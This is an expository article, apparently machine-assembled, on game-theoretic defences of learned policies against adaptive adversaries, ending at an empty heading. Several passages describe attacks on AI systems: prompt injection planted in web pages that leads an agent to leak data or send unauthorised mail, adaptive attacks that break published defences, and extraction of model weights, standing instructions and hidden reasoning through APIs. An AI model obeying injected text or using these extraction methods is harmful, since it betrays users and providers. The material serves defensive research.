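# Making learned policies robust to adaptive adversaries with partial information

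## Policies, adversaries and hidden information

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A learned policy is produced by training rather than written by hand, and is usually a neural network. Many learned policies now act among people and programs that stand to gain if the policy fails. Such an adversary can often watch the policy act, try something, observe the response and try again. It seldom sees the policy's whole internal state, which is everything inside the policy that affects its next action: the network's weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes), its memory, its private observations or goals, and the outcomes of any random choices. Researchers in machine learning, control theory and game theory have worked on defending policies against such adversaries. Here, "defender" refers to both the policy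 under attack and whoever trains and deploys it.

### Three policies under attack

The simulated robot comes from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019). In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by self-play, practising against older versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues then kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker only to beat it. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker, even though it never stood up and just lay on the ground in contorted postures.

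Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to explore continuations before the program moves. The adversary is the other player, and can only place stones or pass.

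The third defender is a language model agent that reads web pages on a user's behalf and can call tools that send mail or change files. Anyone can write a web page, so an attacker can plant text there that pulls the agent away from what the user wanted. This attack is called prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get round the model designer's intentions. A successful injection can make the agent leak private data, delete files or send unauthorised mail.

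### The interaction as a game

All three cases fit one mathematical frame, the partially observable stochastic game. Play goes on in steps. At each step the world is in some state, and each player receives an observation that depends on the state but need not reveal all of it. Each player then picks an action and collects a reward. The state and the two actions together set the probabilities of the next state, and the cycle repeats. (Go, where players take turns, fits too: at each step only one of them has a real choice.)

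| | Robot runner | KataGo | Web-reading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Both bodies and their motion | Board and earlier moves | The user's request, files, mail, web pages |
| Defender observes | Position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints; position of the blocker's joints | The whole board | The request, and whatever pages and tool results it opens |
| Action | Motor commands | A stone or a pass | Text or a tool call |
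| Reward | Crossing the line | Winning | Doing the user's task and nothing harmful |
| Usually hidden from the adversary | The runner's contact forces, its activations | Activations, the search under way | The user's request and files, activations |

In symbols, adapted from *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024), with $d$ for the defender and $a$ for the adversary, the game is

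$$G=(S,\,b_0,\,A_d,\,A_a,\,T,\,O_d,\,O_a,\,Z_d,\,Z_a,\,r_d,\,r_a,\,D,\,\gamma).$$

$S$ is the set of states and $b_0$ gives the probability of starting in each. $A_d$ and $A_a$ are the sets of actions available to the two players. The transition function $T(s'\mid s,a_d,a_a)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under those actions. $O_d$ and $O_a$ are the sets of possible observations, and $Z_i(o_i\mid s,a_d,a_a,s')$ is the probability that player $i$ receives observation $o_i$ after that move. $D$ is the number of steps. Each player $i$ tries to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_i$, its total discounted reward, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If every observation corresponds to exactly one state, the game is fully observable. The board in Go is almost fully observable, and the information hidden from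 an opponent is inside the program.

A player's policy can depend on its history, which is everything the player has observed and done so far. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes player $i$'s history at time $t$ as $h^i_t=(o^i_0,a^i_0,\dots,o^i_t)$ and its policy as $\pi_i(a^i_t\mid h^i_t)$. The environment determines whether a player's history shows the other side's actions. Real networks often keep much less than the full history. The runner in You Shall Not Pass has a plain feed-forward network that reacts only to its current observation, while the goalkeepers and sumo wrestlers in the same set of robot games have recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past forward.

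*Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2020) gives each player a finite-state controller, a machine with a fixed number of memory states. The current memory state and the latest observation determine the probabilities of the next memory state and the next action. Limiting the memory rules out some good policies but makes the search for a policy tractable.

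The model also specifies what each side knows. At time $t$, the defender has its own observations, $\{o^d_0,\dots,o^d_t\}$. The adversary has its own observations and the policy $\mu_d$ to which the defender has committed, $\{o^a_0,\dots,o^a_t\}\cup\{\mu_d\}$. The adversary therefore knows any probabilities in the policy, but not what the defender has observed or which action the defender will draw at the current step. Assuming that the adversary knows the policy is pessimistic, but it is common in computer security, where analysts assume the attacker has studied the design. Real attackers' access varies widely, from the full weights to the outputs alone.

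### What the adversary can change

Early work on attacking learned policies let the adversary alter what the policy observed. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked networks that played four Atari video games by altering the screen images the networks received, without changing the game itself. The policy acted on $x+\eta$ instead of the true image $x$, and the adversary could change no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, $\epsilon=0.001$ was in many cases enough to cut the score by half or more. A change that small is rounded away when a computer stores the image in the usual 256 levels of grey.

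Few attackers outside a laboratory can directly edit what a policy observes. Gleave and colleagues give the example of driving, where pedestrians and other drivers can affect what a car's camera records through their physical actions but cannot add noise to chosen pixels. The researchers therefore studied an adversary that acts in the same environment as the policy it attacks, such as a simulated blocker trying to stop a runner from reaching a finish line.

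Both kinds of attack work through the victim's observations. To find out how the prone blocker won, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a constant typical value. Against an ordinary blocker, the masked runner did worse, and the blocker's wins rose from 47% to 78%. Against the adversarial blocker, the masked runner won 99% of games. The attack therefore depended on the runner's observations, which the blocker had manipulated by moving its own body. For a defender, the practical difference between the two kinds of attack is which observations the adversary can cause. For example, an attacker who plants text on a web page can write anything there, with no $\epsilon$ bound, but cannot edit the user's request.

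An adversary may also change how the environment responds to the policy's actions. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) treats altered dynamics as a separate category from perturbed observations. This adversary need not be a real opponent. In a robust decision problem, the designer assumes that "nature" chooses the least favourable transition probabilities from an allowed set, and plans for that choice. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) treats such problems as games in which the minimising player, which represents the environment, can act differently in two states that look the same to it. A human attacker with the same observations could not do that, so a defence that holds against this "nature" may be more cautious than it needs to be against a human opponent.

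### Static and adaptive adversaries

A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence it meets. An adaptive adversary chooses its next move based on the defence and the defender's earlier responses. It can choose its whole policy $\pi_a$ after studying $\pi_d$, and that policy can react, through the history $h^a_t$, to what the defender does during play.

Test results depend heavily on whether the attacker is static or adaptive. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that a version of KataGo trained on positions from a known attack never lost to the original attacker, but that the attacker won 92% of games after further training against the defended program. Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 published language-model defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers with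 large computing budgets and many attempts at each case succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A static attack's low success rate is therefore little evidence that a defence will resist other attacks.

A frozen defender makes adaptation easier. If $\pi_d$ is fixed and depends only on the state, the adversary can fold it into the world and face a one-player problem with transition probabilities

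$$T_a(s'\mid s,a_a)=\sum_{a_d}\pi_d(a_d\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_d,a_a).$$

When a defender's policy is frozen, the adversary faces a one-player problem and can train with ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and reward. Deployed policies are usually frozen, since engineers in safety-critical fields validate a model once and then leave it unchanged. Gleave and colleagues trained a blocker this way against a runner, without seeing the runner's weights or activations, in less than 3% of the time steps used to train the runner. If the defender has memory or private observations, the adversary's problem becomes partially observable, and the adversary has to act on a belief, a set of probabilities over what it cannot see.

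### Best responses and mixed strategies

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which hiding something pays. Defender and adversary each turn a penny to heads or tails in secret, then show them. If the pennies match, the adversary wins the defender's penny; if they differ, the defender wins the adversary's. The defender's winnings are:

| | Adversary: heads | Adversary: tails |
|---|---|---|
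| Defender: heads | −1 | +1 |
| Defender: tails | +1 | −1 |

A pure strategy is a complete plan of action without randomness. Here it is "heads" or "tails"; in a longer game it assigns one action to every possible history. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over these plans, and the draw is the plan selected from it. A best response is a strategy that does best against a fixed opponent.

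Suppose the defender shows heads with probability $p$. An adversary that always plays heads gains $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ pennies per round on average, and one that always plays tails gains $1-2p$, so the adversary's best response earns $|2p-1|$. This is one penny per round against a defender that always shows heads, 0.2 at $p=0.6$, and zero at $p=\tfrac12$, where no strategy lets the adversary earn more. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the players are in equilibrium when each shows heads with probability $\tfrac12$. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. None exists here without randomising, because whatever the two pennies show, the loser would have won by showing the other side.

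John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the general result. Take any two-player game with finitely many pure strategies in which one side's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Let $M$ be the table of the defender's winnings, $x$ the defender's mixed strategy and $y$ the adversary's. Then

$$\max_x\min_y\,x^{\top}My=\min_y\max_x\,x^{\top}My=v.$$

On the left side, the defender commits to its probabilities first, and the adversary, knowing them, plays a best response. On the right side, the adversary commits first and the defender responds. The number $v$ is the value of the game. In matching pennies with only pure strategies, the left side is −1 and the right side is +1, so going second raises the defender's payoff by 2. With mixed strategies, both sides are 0 and the order doesn't matter. A defender can therefore publish its equilibrium probabilities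 without losing anything, as long as each draw stays secret until the adversary has committed to a move.

The three cases do not clearly meet the theorem's conditions. A robot's motor commands vary continuously, so it has infinitely many pure strategies, and such games can lack a value unless the payoffs meet some continuity requirement. The web agent's game is probably not zero-sum, because a thief who gains a password does not gain the same amount that a user loses when a day's work is lost. In that game, the left-hand side is still the reward that a defender can secure even if the adversary cares only about doing harm.

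Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this ideal. It is the amount that a best-responding adversary gains against the policy beyond the value of the game:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_d)=\max_{\pi_a}u_a(\pi_d,\pi_a)-v_a,$$

where $u_a$ is the adversary's expected gain and $v_a=-v$ is what the game is worth to it under best play. A lopsided version of matching pennies shows why the second term is there. Let the adversary win three pennies when both coins show heads, and leave the other payoffs alone. Playing heads now earns it $3p-(1-p)=4p-1$, and playing tails still earns $1-2p$. The defender does best by making these equal, at $p=\tfrac13$, where it loses a third of a penny per round. No policy can avoid that loss, so it does not count as exploitability. A defender that went on tossing a fair coin would lose a whole penny per round to an adversary that always played heads, and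 its exploitability would be $1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$. Randomising with the wrong probabilities can be costly.

Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states, so nobody can compute the best response to a Go policy. Wang and colleagues note that training an adversary gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. A failed attack doesn't give an upper bound, because a better attacker may exist.

### How long a secret lasts

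Suppose the pennies game lasts 100 rounds against the same adversary. If the defender tosses a fair coin once and shows that face every round, the adversary breaks even on average in the first round, then wins the other 99 because it has seen the face. If the defender tosses again every ten rounds and the adversary knows the schedule, the adversary can expect to win 90 pennies. If the defender tosses again every round, the adversary can expect to win nothing, however long it watches. The adversary's expected winnings depend on how often the defender tosses the coin, even though the coin is fair and initially hidden in every case.

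Learned policies have both kinds of secret. KataGo's weights and an agent's standing instructions stay the same over thousands of games or sessions, and each response may reveal a little about them. A random draw can be new at every step, but it protects the defender only to the extent that the defender can tolerate acting at random. What can a defender gain from the parts of itself that the adversary cannot see, and how long does the gain last?

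## Writing down what the adversary can see

What a defender gains by hiding its internal state depends on which parts stay hidden, from whom and until when. Two attackers can both have "partial information" and have almost nothing else in common, so anyone who wants to test a defence, or prove something about it, needs a more exact statement. One way to write it:

1. List the parts of the internal state: weights, activations, memory, private goals and observations, random draws, and output scores (the numbers a network gives to each possible action or word before the system picks one).
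2. For each part, note whether the adversary sees it.
3. If so, note when: before the defender acts, or only afterwards.
4. If not, note whether the adversary could infer it anyway, from the defender's responses to queries or from a similar model.
5. Note how many attempts the adversary gets and what it learns from each.

As in matching pennies, a fresh random draw protects the defender only if the adversary has to move before seeing it. Let $m_t$ be whatever the adversary reads from the defender's internal state at step $t$. If the adversary reads $m_t$ before acting, its policy is $\pi_a(a^a_t\mid h^a_t,m_0,\dots,m_t)$. If it reads $m_t$ after acting, its policy depends only on readings up to $m_{t-1}$, along with $h^a_t$. If the adversary sees none of the internal state, $m_t$ is empty.

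Step 4 is included because attackers often work on a substitute model. According to the history in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute for an image classifier in 2017, using only the outputs of its public interface, then used it to make altered images that also fooled the original. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes the same idea working on text, where a substitute trained on a language model's written responses helped recover online-service passwords that three deployed models had memorised from their training data.

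An adversary can also learn from failed attempts. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) gave language models a secret to keep and found that, in two of the three models it checked, refusals depended partly on the secret, so a refusal could reveal something about it.

### Levels of access

Researchers usually shorten such a list to a label. A white-box adversary sees the weights and activations. A grey-box adversary can run the network on inputs of its choice and read the outputs, but cannot see the weights. A black-box adversary sees only the outputs of the deployed system.

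Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black-box access. In the first, the attacker sees output scores for all possible words or classes, and in the second, it sees only the finished text or a single label. Their attacker can send any input in both settings, so for a language model, black-box access with scores is close to grey-box access.

The labels leave out timing, attempts and feedback. Here is the fuller list for the robot runner, the Go program and the web-reading agent:

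| | Robot runner | KataGo | Web-reading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden; an attacker could train a substitute on recorded movements | Public, so known before play | Usually hidden; similar models are public |
| Activations | Hidden | Hidden in a match; an attacker can compute them on its own copy | Hidden, unless the attacker can take measurements near the hardware |
| Memory | None | The search under way: hidden in a match, roughly reproducible on a copy | Conversation, files and unshown reasoning: hidden, sometimes recoverable |
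| Private goal or observations | Goal known; contact forces hidden | None | User's request and standing instructions: hidden, but queries often recover the instructions |
| Random draw | Seen afterwards, in the movement | Seen afterwards, in the move | Seen afterwards, if the attacker receives the text |
| Output scores | Hidden | Available from a copy, for any position | Hidden or limited, depending on the provider |
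| Attempts | Many in simulation, few against a physical robot | Unlimited against a copy | Many on the attacker's own account, perhaps one against a given user |
| Feedback | Movement and result | Moves, scores and result | The full response on the attacker's own account; against a user, perhaps only whether stolen data arrives |

KataGo's opponent sees only the stones during a match, but it can have close to white-box access to KataGo beforehand. The web agent's attacker can also see more while preparing than during the attack. It can test its text on its own account, where it sees every response, and then plant the final version on a page where it may never learn what happened. A test that allows only one attempt without feedback would leave out this preparation.

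### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and learns how it works. Only the key should need to stay secret, and users should be able to change the key at will. Nasr and colleagues cite him for their assumption that the attacker knows a defence's design and has plenty of computing power. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes more computation than anyone has, but they don't count one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day.

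Kerckhoffs's demand for a changeable key suggests sorting secrets by how easily the defender can replace them. Random draws are the easiest to replace, and a password or cryptographic key takes minutes to change. A policy's weights take longer. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *SUB-PLAY* that a manufacturer of drones or legged robots may leave a policy fixed for months or years between updates. Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied. The developer can train a new model, but attackers can still practise on the old one, and some of the attacks they find may work on its successor.

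Keeping the weights hidden can still slow an attacker down. But if a defence depends on hidden weights and they leak, the defender has to build a new policy, whereas the defender can restore a defence that depends on a key by changing the key.

### What seeing the internal state is worth

*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an attacker gains by seeing inside its target. The experiments used a simulated football game in which each policy controls an 11-player team by choosing from 19 possible actions. Each policy observes a coarse map of both teams, the ball and the active player. It gains 1 point for scoring a goal, loses 1 for conceding, and gains 0.1 for moving the ball a tenth of the way up the pitch.

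The researchers trained 20 target policies for 50 million steps each. For the first half of training, the opponent was a scripted program and the targets got a bonus for varying their actions. For the second half, the opponent was another learned policy and the targets paid a penalty for varying them. Casper and colleagues then froze the targets and trained four kinds of adversary against them, also for 50 million steps:

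| Adversary | What it saw besides the pitch | p-value against the black-box control |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box control | Nothing | |
| Action and value | The target's probabilities for its 19 actions, and its estimate of its future reward | 0.00638 |
| Latent | Activations of the target's final layer | 0.00001 |
| Full | All of the above | 0.00002 |

(The p-values come from one-sided tests of whether each adversary beat the control.)

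All three adversaries with inside information learned faster than the black-box control and ended up stronger. The two that saw activations did best, performing as well after 5 million steps as the control did after 50 million.

Casper and colleagues showed the adversary the target's value estimate because, in a roughly zero-sum game, $V_a(s)\approx -V_d(s)$, where $V_a$ and $V_d$ are the adversary's and the target's expected future rewards from state $s$. An adversary that can read $V_d$ can therefore estimate its own value more easily. The final layer's activations contain more information, since the target computes both its value estimate and its action probabilities from them. The target's representation of the pitch may have helped the adversary more than a forecast of the next action did, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

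The adversary received all this information before choosing its own action at the same step. It saw the target's action probabilities but not the action sampled from them. Not seeing the sampled action may have been only a small disadvantage here, because the penalty for varied actions pushed the targets towards near-certain choices, which the adversary could usually predict from the probabilities. The tenfold speed-up could well be smaller against a defender that randomises its actions more.

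The advantage was much smaller in a second experiment, on GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters. The adversary tried to make the model write text that an automatic classifier would score as toxic. After the model wrote 10 tokens (words or parts of words), the adversary received a numerical summary of them and changed the model's activations at the fourth layer. The model then wrote 15 more tokens. The white-box adversary could also read that layer's activations before changing them. Casper and colleagues trained nine adversaries of each kind for 150,000 steps. The white-box adversaries were ahead at 90,000 steps (p = 0.00193), but by the end the two kinds performed about equally.

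Even the "black-box" control in this experiment could change the model's activations, which ordinary users of a deployed model cannot do. So the comparison measures how much reading activations helps an attacker who can already change them, and we can learn little from it about an outside attacker. Casper and colleagues also trained HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, against white-box adversaries and found no clear improvement over training against black-box ones.

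White-box attacks arguably help defenders more than attackers, since developers can look inside their own model and attackers usually can't. An outside auditor with only black-box access may therefore miss flaws that the developer could find. Where the weights are public, as with KataGo, attackers can look inside the model too.

### Adversaries that see part of the environment

Casper's football adversaries always saw the whole pitch. Ma and colleagues studied adversaries that see only part of the environment and none of the defender's internal state. In their two-dimensional simulations, the defender is a team of slow predators that can see everything, and the attacker controls faster prey. The researchers limited the prey's view in three ways: the prey could randomly fail to see a predator, predators beyond a certain distance were invisible, or a forest hid whoever was inside it.

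An attacker trained on such patchy observations may learn poorly, because a single policy must handle very different amounts of information. Ma and colleagues' method, SUB-PLAY, trains a separate policy for each number of visible predators. With three predators, there are four policies, for zero to three in view, and each prey switches between them as the number changes. Some numbers come up rarely (in one setting, a prey saw no predators 4% of the time), so the policies share some of their training experience.

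| Limit on the prey's view | Predators' performance, as a share of the baseline | Average improvement over an earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 52% | 32% |
| Distance | 56% | 27% |
| Forest | 59% | 50% |

Performance here combines how often the predators caught the prey and how often they collided with it. The baseline, a scripted prey that moved at a fixed speed and direction until it hit something, is not a demanding comparison. The earlier attack trained without splitting the game up.

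The attack still worked even when the prey could see no predators. In one setting, it worked better with a quarter of the sightings missing than with a full view, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the simpler input. A more ordinary explanation for both results is that the trained prey mostly fled to the edge of the map at top speed, which requires little information. An adversary that must respond closely to what the defender does, as in Go, would probably lose more from a restricted view.

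The prey also kept receiving their reward throughout training, so they could learn which behaviour worked even when they couldn't observe why. Hiding observations from an attacker protects less if the attacker still learns the outcome of every attempt.

### Recovering hidden parameters through an interface

Companies that keep a language model's weights to themselves still sell access to it through an API, an interface that other programs can query. Researchers have used these interfaces to recover parts of the hidden model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the shape of the final layer. For a prompt $p$, the network computes a vector $g(p)$ of $h$ numbers and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

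$$z(p)=W\,g(p),\qquad W\in\mathbb{R}^{l\times h},\qquad h\ll l.$$

Each $z(p)$ is a long list of scores, but it has only $h$ degrees of freedom. As an attacker collects scores for more prompts, the number of linearly independent lists grows to $h$ and then stops, so the attacker learns $h$, the width of the model. The attacker can also use the same data to recover $W$ up to multiplication by an unknown $h\times h$ matrix.

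With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues spent under 20 dollars to recover the final layers of its older models ada and babbage, which have widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They saw no obvious way to go beyond the last layer and no immediate practical harm from learning it. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

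Recovering the rest of the last layer is much more expensive. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use the fact that most models rescale $g(p)$ to a standard length before the final multiplication, so the possible vectors lie on a sphere and the scores lie on a many-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who found the ellipse would know how the layer stretches, rotates and shifts its input. The number of samples this takes grows with the square of the width, and the cost grows faster than the cube of the width. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, at September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about 1,000 dollars for babbage-002, 150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. By a rough extrapolation, fitting the ellipse for the largest of these would take thousands of years after the queries were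 done.

Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipse as a secret key that would let a trusted party check whether a given model produced a given output. Kerckhoffs held that a key should be easy to change, but changing this one means changing the model's parameters. They also note that forging the ellipse is only polynomially hard, which falls far short of a cryptographic guarantee.

Accounts differ on how many scores providers now return. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI was the only major provider still returning any, and only for a few models. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 per token as the usual maximum. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes most commercial interfaces as returning only the score of the token the model produced. The entry for output scores in a list like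 the one above should therefore name a provider and a date.

Even one score per token reveals something about a model's dimensions. Ellis and colleagues combined these scores with the model's response time to estimate width, depth (the number of layers) and total size, and tested the method on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Their width estimates were off by 23% on average, and exactly right in four cases. For models above 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%, assuming the width was known accurately. When they used their own width estimates for a set of larger models, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for total size.

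The method needed a median of 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times what the 2024 attack would need. At a dollar per million tokens, that would cost 400,000 dollars. So the interface changes made the attack far more expensive without ruling it out, although Ellis and colleagues didn't test their method on a commercial service.

An attacker who wants only a rough estimate of a model's size doesn't need scores or timing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates size from text alone, by asking models obscure factual questions. A model has to store such facts in its weights, so knowing more of them suggests more parameters. Li calibrated the method on 93 open models, and 72% of the estimates for held-out models were within a factor of two of the true size. For closed models that refuse many questions, the method gives only a lower bound.

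Small networks are far more exposed to copying. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) recovered functionally equivalent copies of ReLU networks from only their final labels. Units in these networks output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Extracting a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on a single processor core. The predators in Ma's simulations use much smaller networks, with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units.

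Papers disagree about how the difficulty of extraction grows with the size of the network. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claims that the time an attack needs grows only polynomially. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) objects that a single unit that is almost always active can block the attack, and that finding an input that switches such a unit off becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. *Normal Alignment* (2026) has since improved the attack's sign-recovery step, but that alone does not answer the objection.

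Chen's named benchmarks were image-recognition tasks, and the attacker could feed the network any input. A blocker facing a robot runner can give it only the observations that the blocker's own body can produce, but an attacker who buys the same robot and takes it to a laboratory might be able to feed its controller any input. It seems prudent to treat a small controller's weights as recoverable whenever outsiders can run it on inputs they choose.

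Attackers have had more success recovering the memory and instructions of large language models than their weights. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that simple text queries reliably extract the standing instructions of deployed models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports recovering reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google conceal from users. For models that run on a local device, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports inferring activations from electromagnetic emissions and reconstructing the gist of short prompts, all of which had the same simple form. A provider can rewrite leaked instructions in minutes, but until it closes the leak, the same queries are likely to recover the new ones.

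## Deciding whether to randomise

A defender that randomises its actions is harder to predict, but it will sometimes take an action it would otherwise reject. Whether randomising is worthwhile depends on whether the adversary reacts to the defender's probabilities, reacts to the action drawn, or does not react.

### When hiding a draw helps

Let $u(i,j)$ be the defender's payoff when it follows pure plan $i$ and the adversary follows pure plan $j$, and let the defender pick plan $i$ with probability $x_i$. If the adversary plays the same $j$ regardless of what the defender does, the defender earns $\sum_i x_i u(i,j)$ on average. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the defender does at least as well by always using the plan that is best against $j$.

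Now suppose the adversary sees the draw before it moves. It picks the $j$ that is worst for whichever plan came up, so the defender earns

$$V_{\text{seen}}(x)=\sum_i x_i\min_j u(i,j)\;\le\;\max_i\min_j u(i,j).$$

The left side is an average of the values of the pure plans, and the right side is the best of those values, so the defender gains nothing by randomising. This also holds when the game isn't zero-sum, because if the adversary does what is best for itself, the defender's payoff is still an average over its pure plans. In a game with many steps, the same reasoning works backwards from the last step, as long as the defender observes the full state.

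An adversary that knows the probabilities but not the draw has to choose one $j$ to use against every plan that might have come up:

$$V_{\text{hidden}}(x)=\min_j\sum_i x_i\,u(i,j)\;\ge\;\sum_i x_i\min_j u(i,j).$$

The inequality holds because no single $j$ can hurt any plan more than the $j$ chosen for that plan. The gap between the two sides is the value of keeping the draw secret. A mixed strategy can beat every pure plan only against an adversary who chooses $j$ without seeing the draw.

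*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models an intruder moving through a company network while a defender places intrusion detectors. It allows only deterministic placements, because companies often find randomised responses difficult to implement. This restriction doesn't hurt the defender when the attacker sees the placement, or when the attacker is "blind" and doesn't react to the defender because it assumes every placement is equally likely. It could hurt the defender in the paper's third setting, where the attacker forms a belief from how often it has seen each placement.

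### A guard and two targets

A guard can protect one of two targets, worth 3 and 1. An attacker strikes one of them and destroys it unless the guard is there. The defender's losses are:

| | Attack target 1 | Attack target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard target 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guard target 2 | 3 | 0 |

If the attacker can see the guard, it strikes the unguarded target. The defender then loses 1 if it guards target 1 and 3 if it guards target 2, so its best choice is to guard target 1.

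Suppose instead that the defender guards target 1 with probability $p$ and target 2 otherwise, without revealing which one is guarded. The defender loses $3(1-p)$ on average if the attacker chooses target 1, and $p$ if the attacker chooses target 2. The attacker chooses the target with the larger average loss. Raising $p$ reduces the loss at target 1 and increases the loss at target 2, so the larger loss is smallest when the two are equal. Setting $3(1-p)=p$ gives $p=\tfrac34$, and the defender loses 0.75 on average.

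Now let the draw leak with probability $q$. If it leaks, the attacker strikes the unguarded target, and the average loss is $p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 3=3-2p$. If it doesn't leak, the attacker still knows $p$. The overall loss is

$$L(p)=q(3-2p)+(1-q)\max\{3(1-p),\,p\}.$$

For $p$ below $\tfrac34$, this simplifies to $3-(3-q)p$, which falls as $p$ rises, so the best $p$ is never below $\tfrac34$. For $p$ above $\tfrac34$, it simplifies to $3q+(1-3q)p$. This rises with $p$ when $q<\tfrac13$, so the best choice is still $p=\tfrac34$, with a loss of

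$$3q+\tfrac34(1-3q)=0.75+0.75q.$$

At $q=\tfrac13$ the loss reaches 1, the same as for a guard who always stands at target 1. For larger $q$, $L$ falls as $p$ rises, so the defender should stop randomising and set $p=1$. A defender that kept $p=\tfrac34$ while every draw leaked would lose 1.5, which is 50% more than one that never randomised.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, compare an intruder that sees a sensor's position with one that knows only the probability of each position. Their smallest example has two routes and one perfect sensor, and the intruder may use both routes at once. On each route the intruder uses, it gains 3 and the defender loses 1 if it gets through, while it loses 1 and the defender gains 1 if the sensor catches it. If the intruder sees the sensor, it takes only the other route, and the defender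 gets −1. If the defender picks each position with probability ½ and hides the choice, each route is worth $\tfrac12\cdot3-\tfrac12\cdot1=1$ to the intruder on average. The intruder therefore uses both routes, the sensor catches it on one of them, and the defender gets 0.

Hiding the draw also makes the attacker's calculation harder. Lin and colleagues show that an attacker that sees the sensors can find its best route with a standard shortest-path method. If it knows only the probabilities, finding the best route is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The defender's problem is NP-hard too.

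### Committing to a mixed strategy

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, learns it and responds. A frozen policy puts its developer in the leader's position, because attackers can study it before they act. In a zero-sum game, leading with a mixed strategy costs nothing and gains nothing. In other games it can be an advantage, as an example from Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008), in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, shows. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

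| | Follower: C | Follower: D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader: B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader gets more from A than from B whatever the follower does, so if both move at once, the leader plays A, the follower plays C, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to B, the follower plays D and the leader gets 3. The leader does better still by committing to play A and B with probability ½ each. The follower then expects ½ from C and 1 from D, so it plays D, and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

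The leader can do better than the even mixture. If it plays A with probability $p$, the follower earns $p$ from C and $2(1-p)$ from D, so it plays D as long as $p<\tfrac23$. The leader's payoff is then $4p+3(1-p)=3+p$, which approaches $3\tfrac23$ as $p$ approaches $\tfrac23$. At exactly $p=\tfrac23$ the follower is indifferent, and most of the theory assumes that it breaks the tie in the leader's favour. If it doesn't, the leader can get as close to $3\tfrac23$ as it likes without reaching it. This again requires the draw to stay hidden. If the follower sees whether A or B came up, the even mixture earns the leader $\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac12\cdot3=2.5$, less than the 3 it gets from committing to B.

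### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

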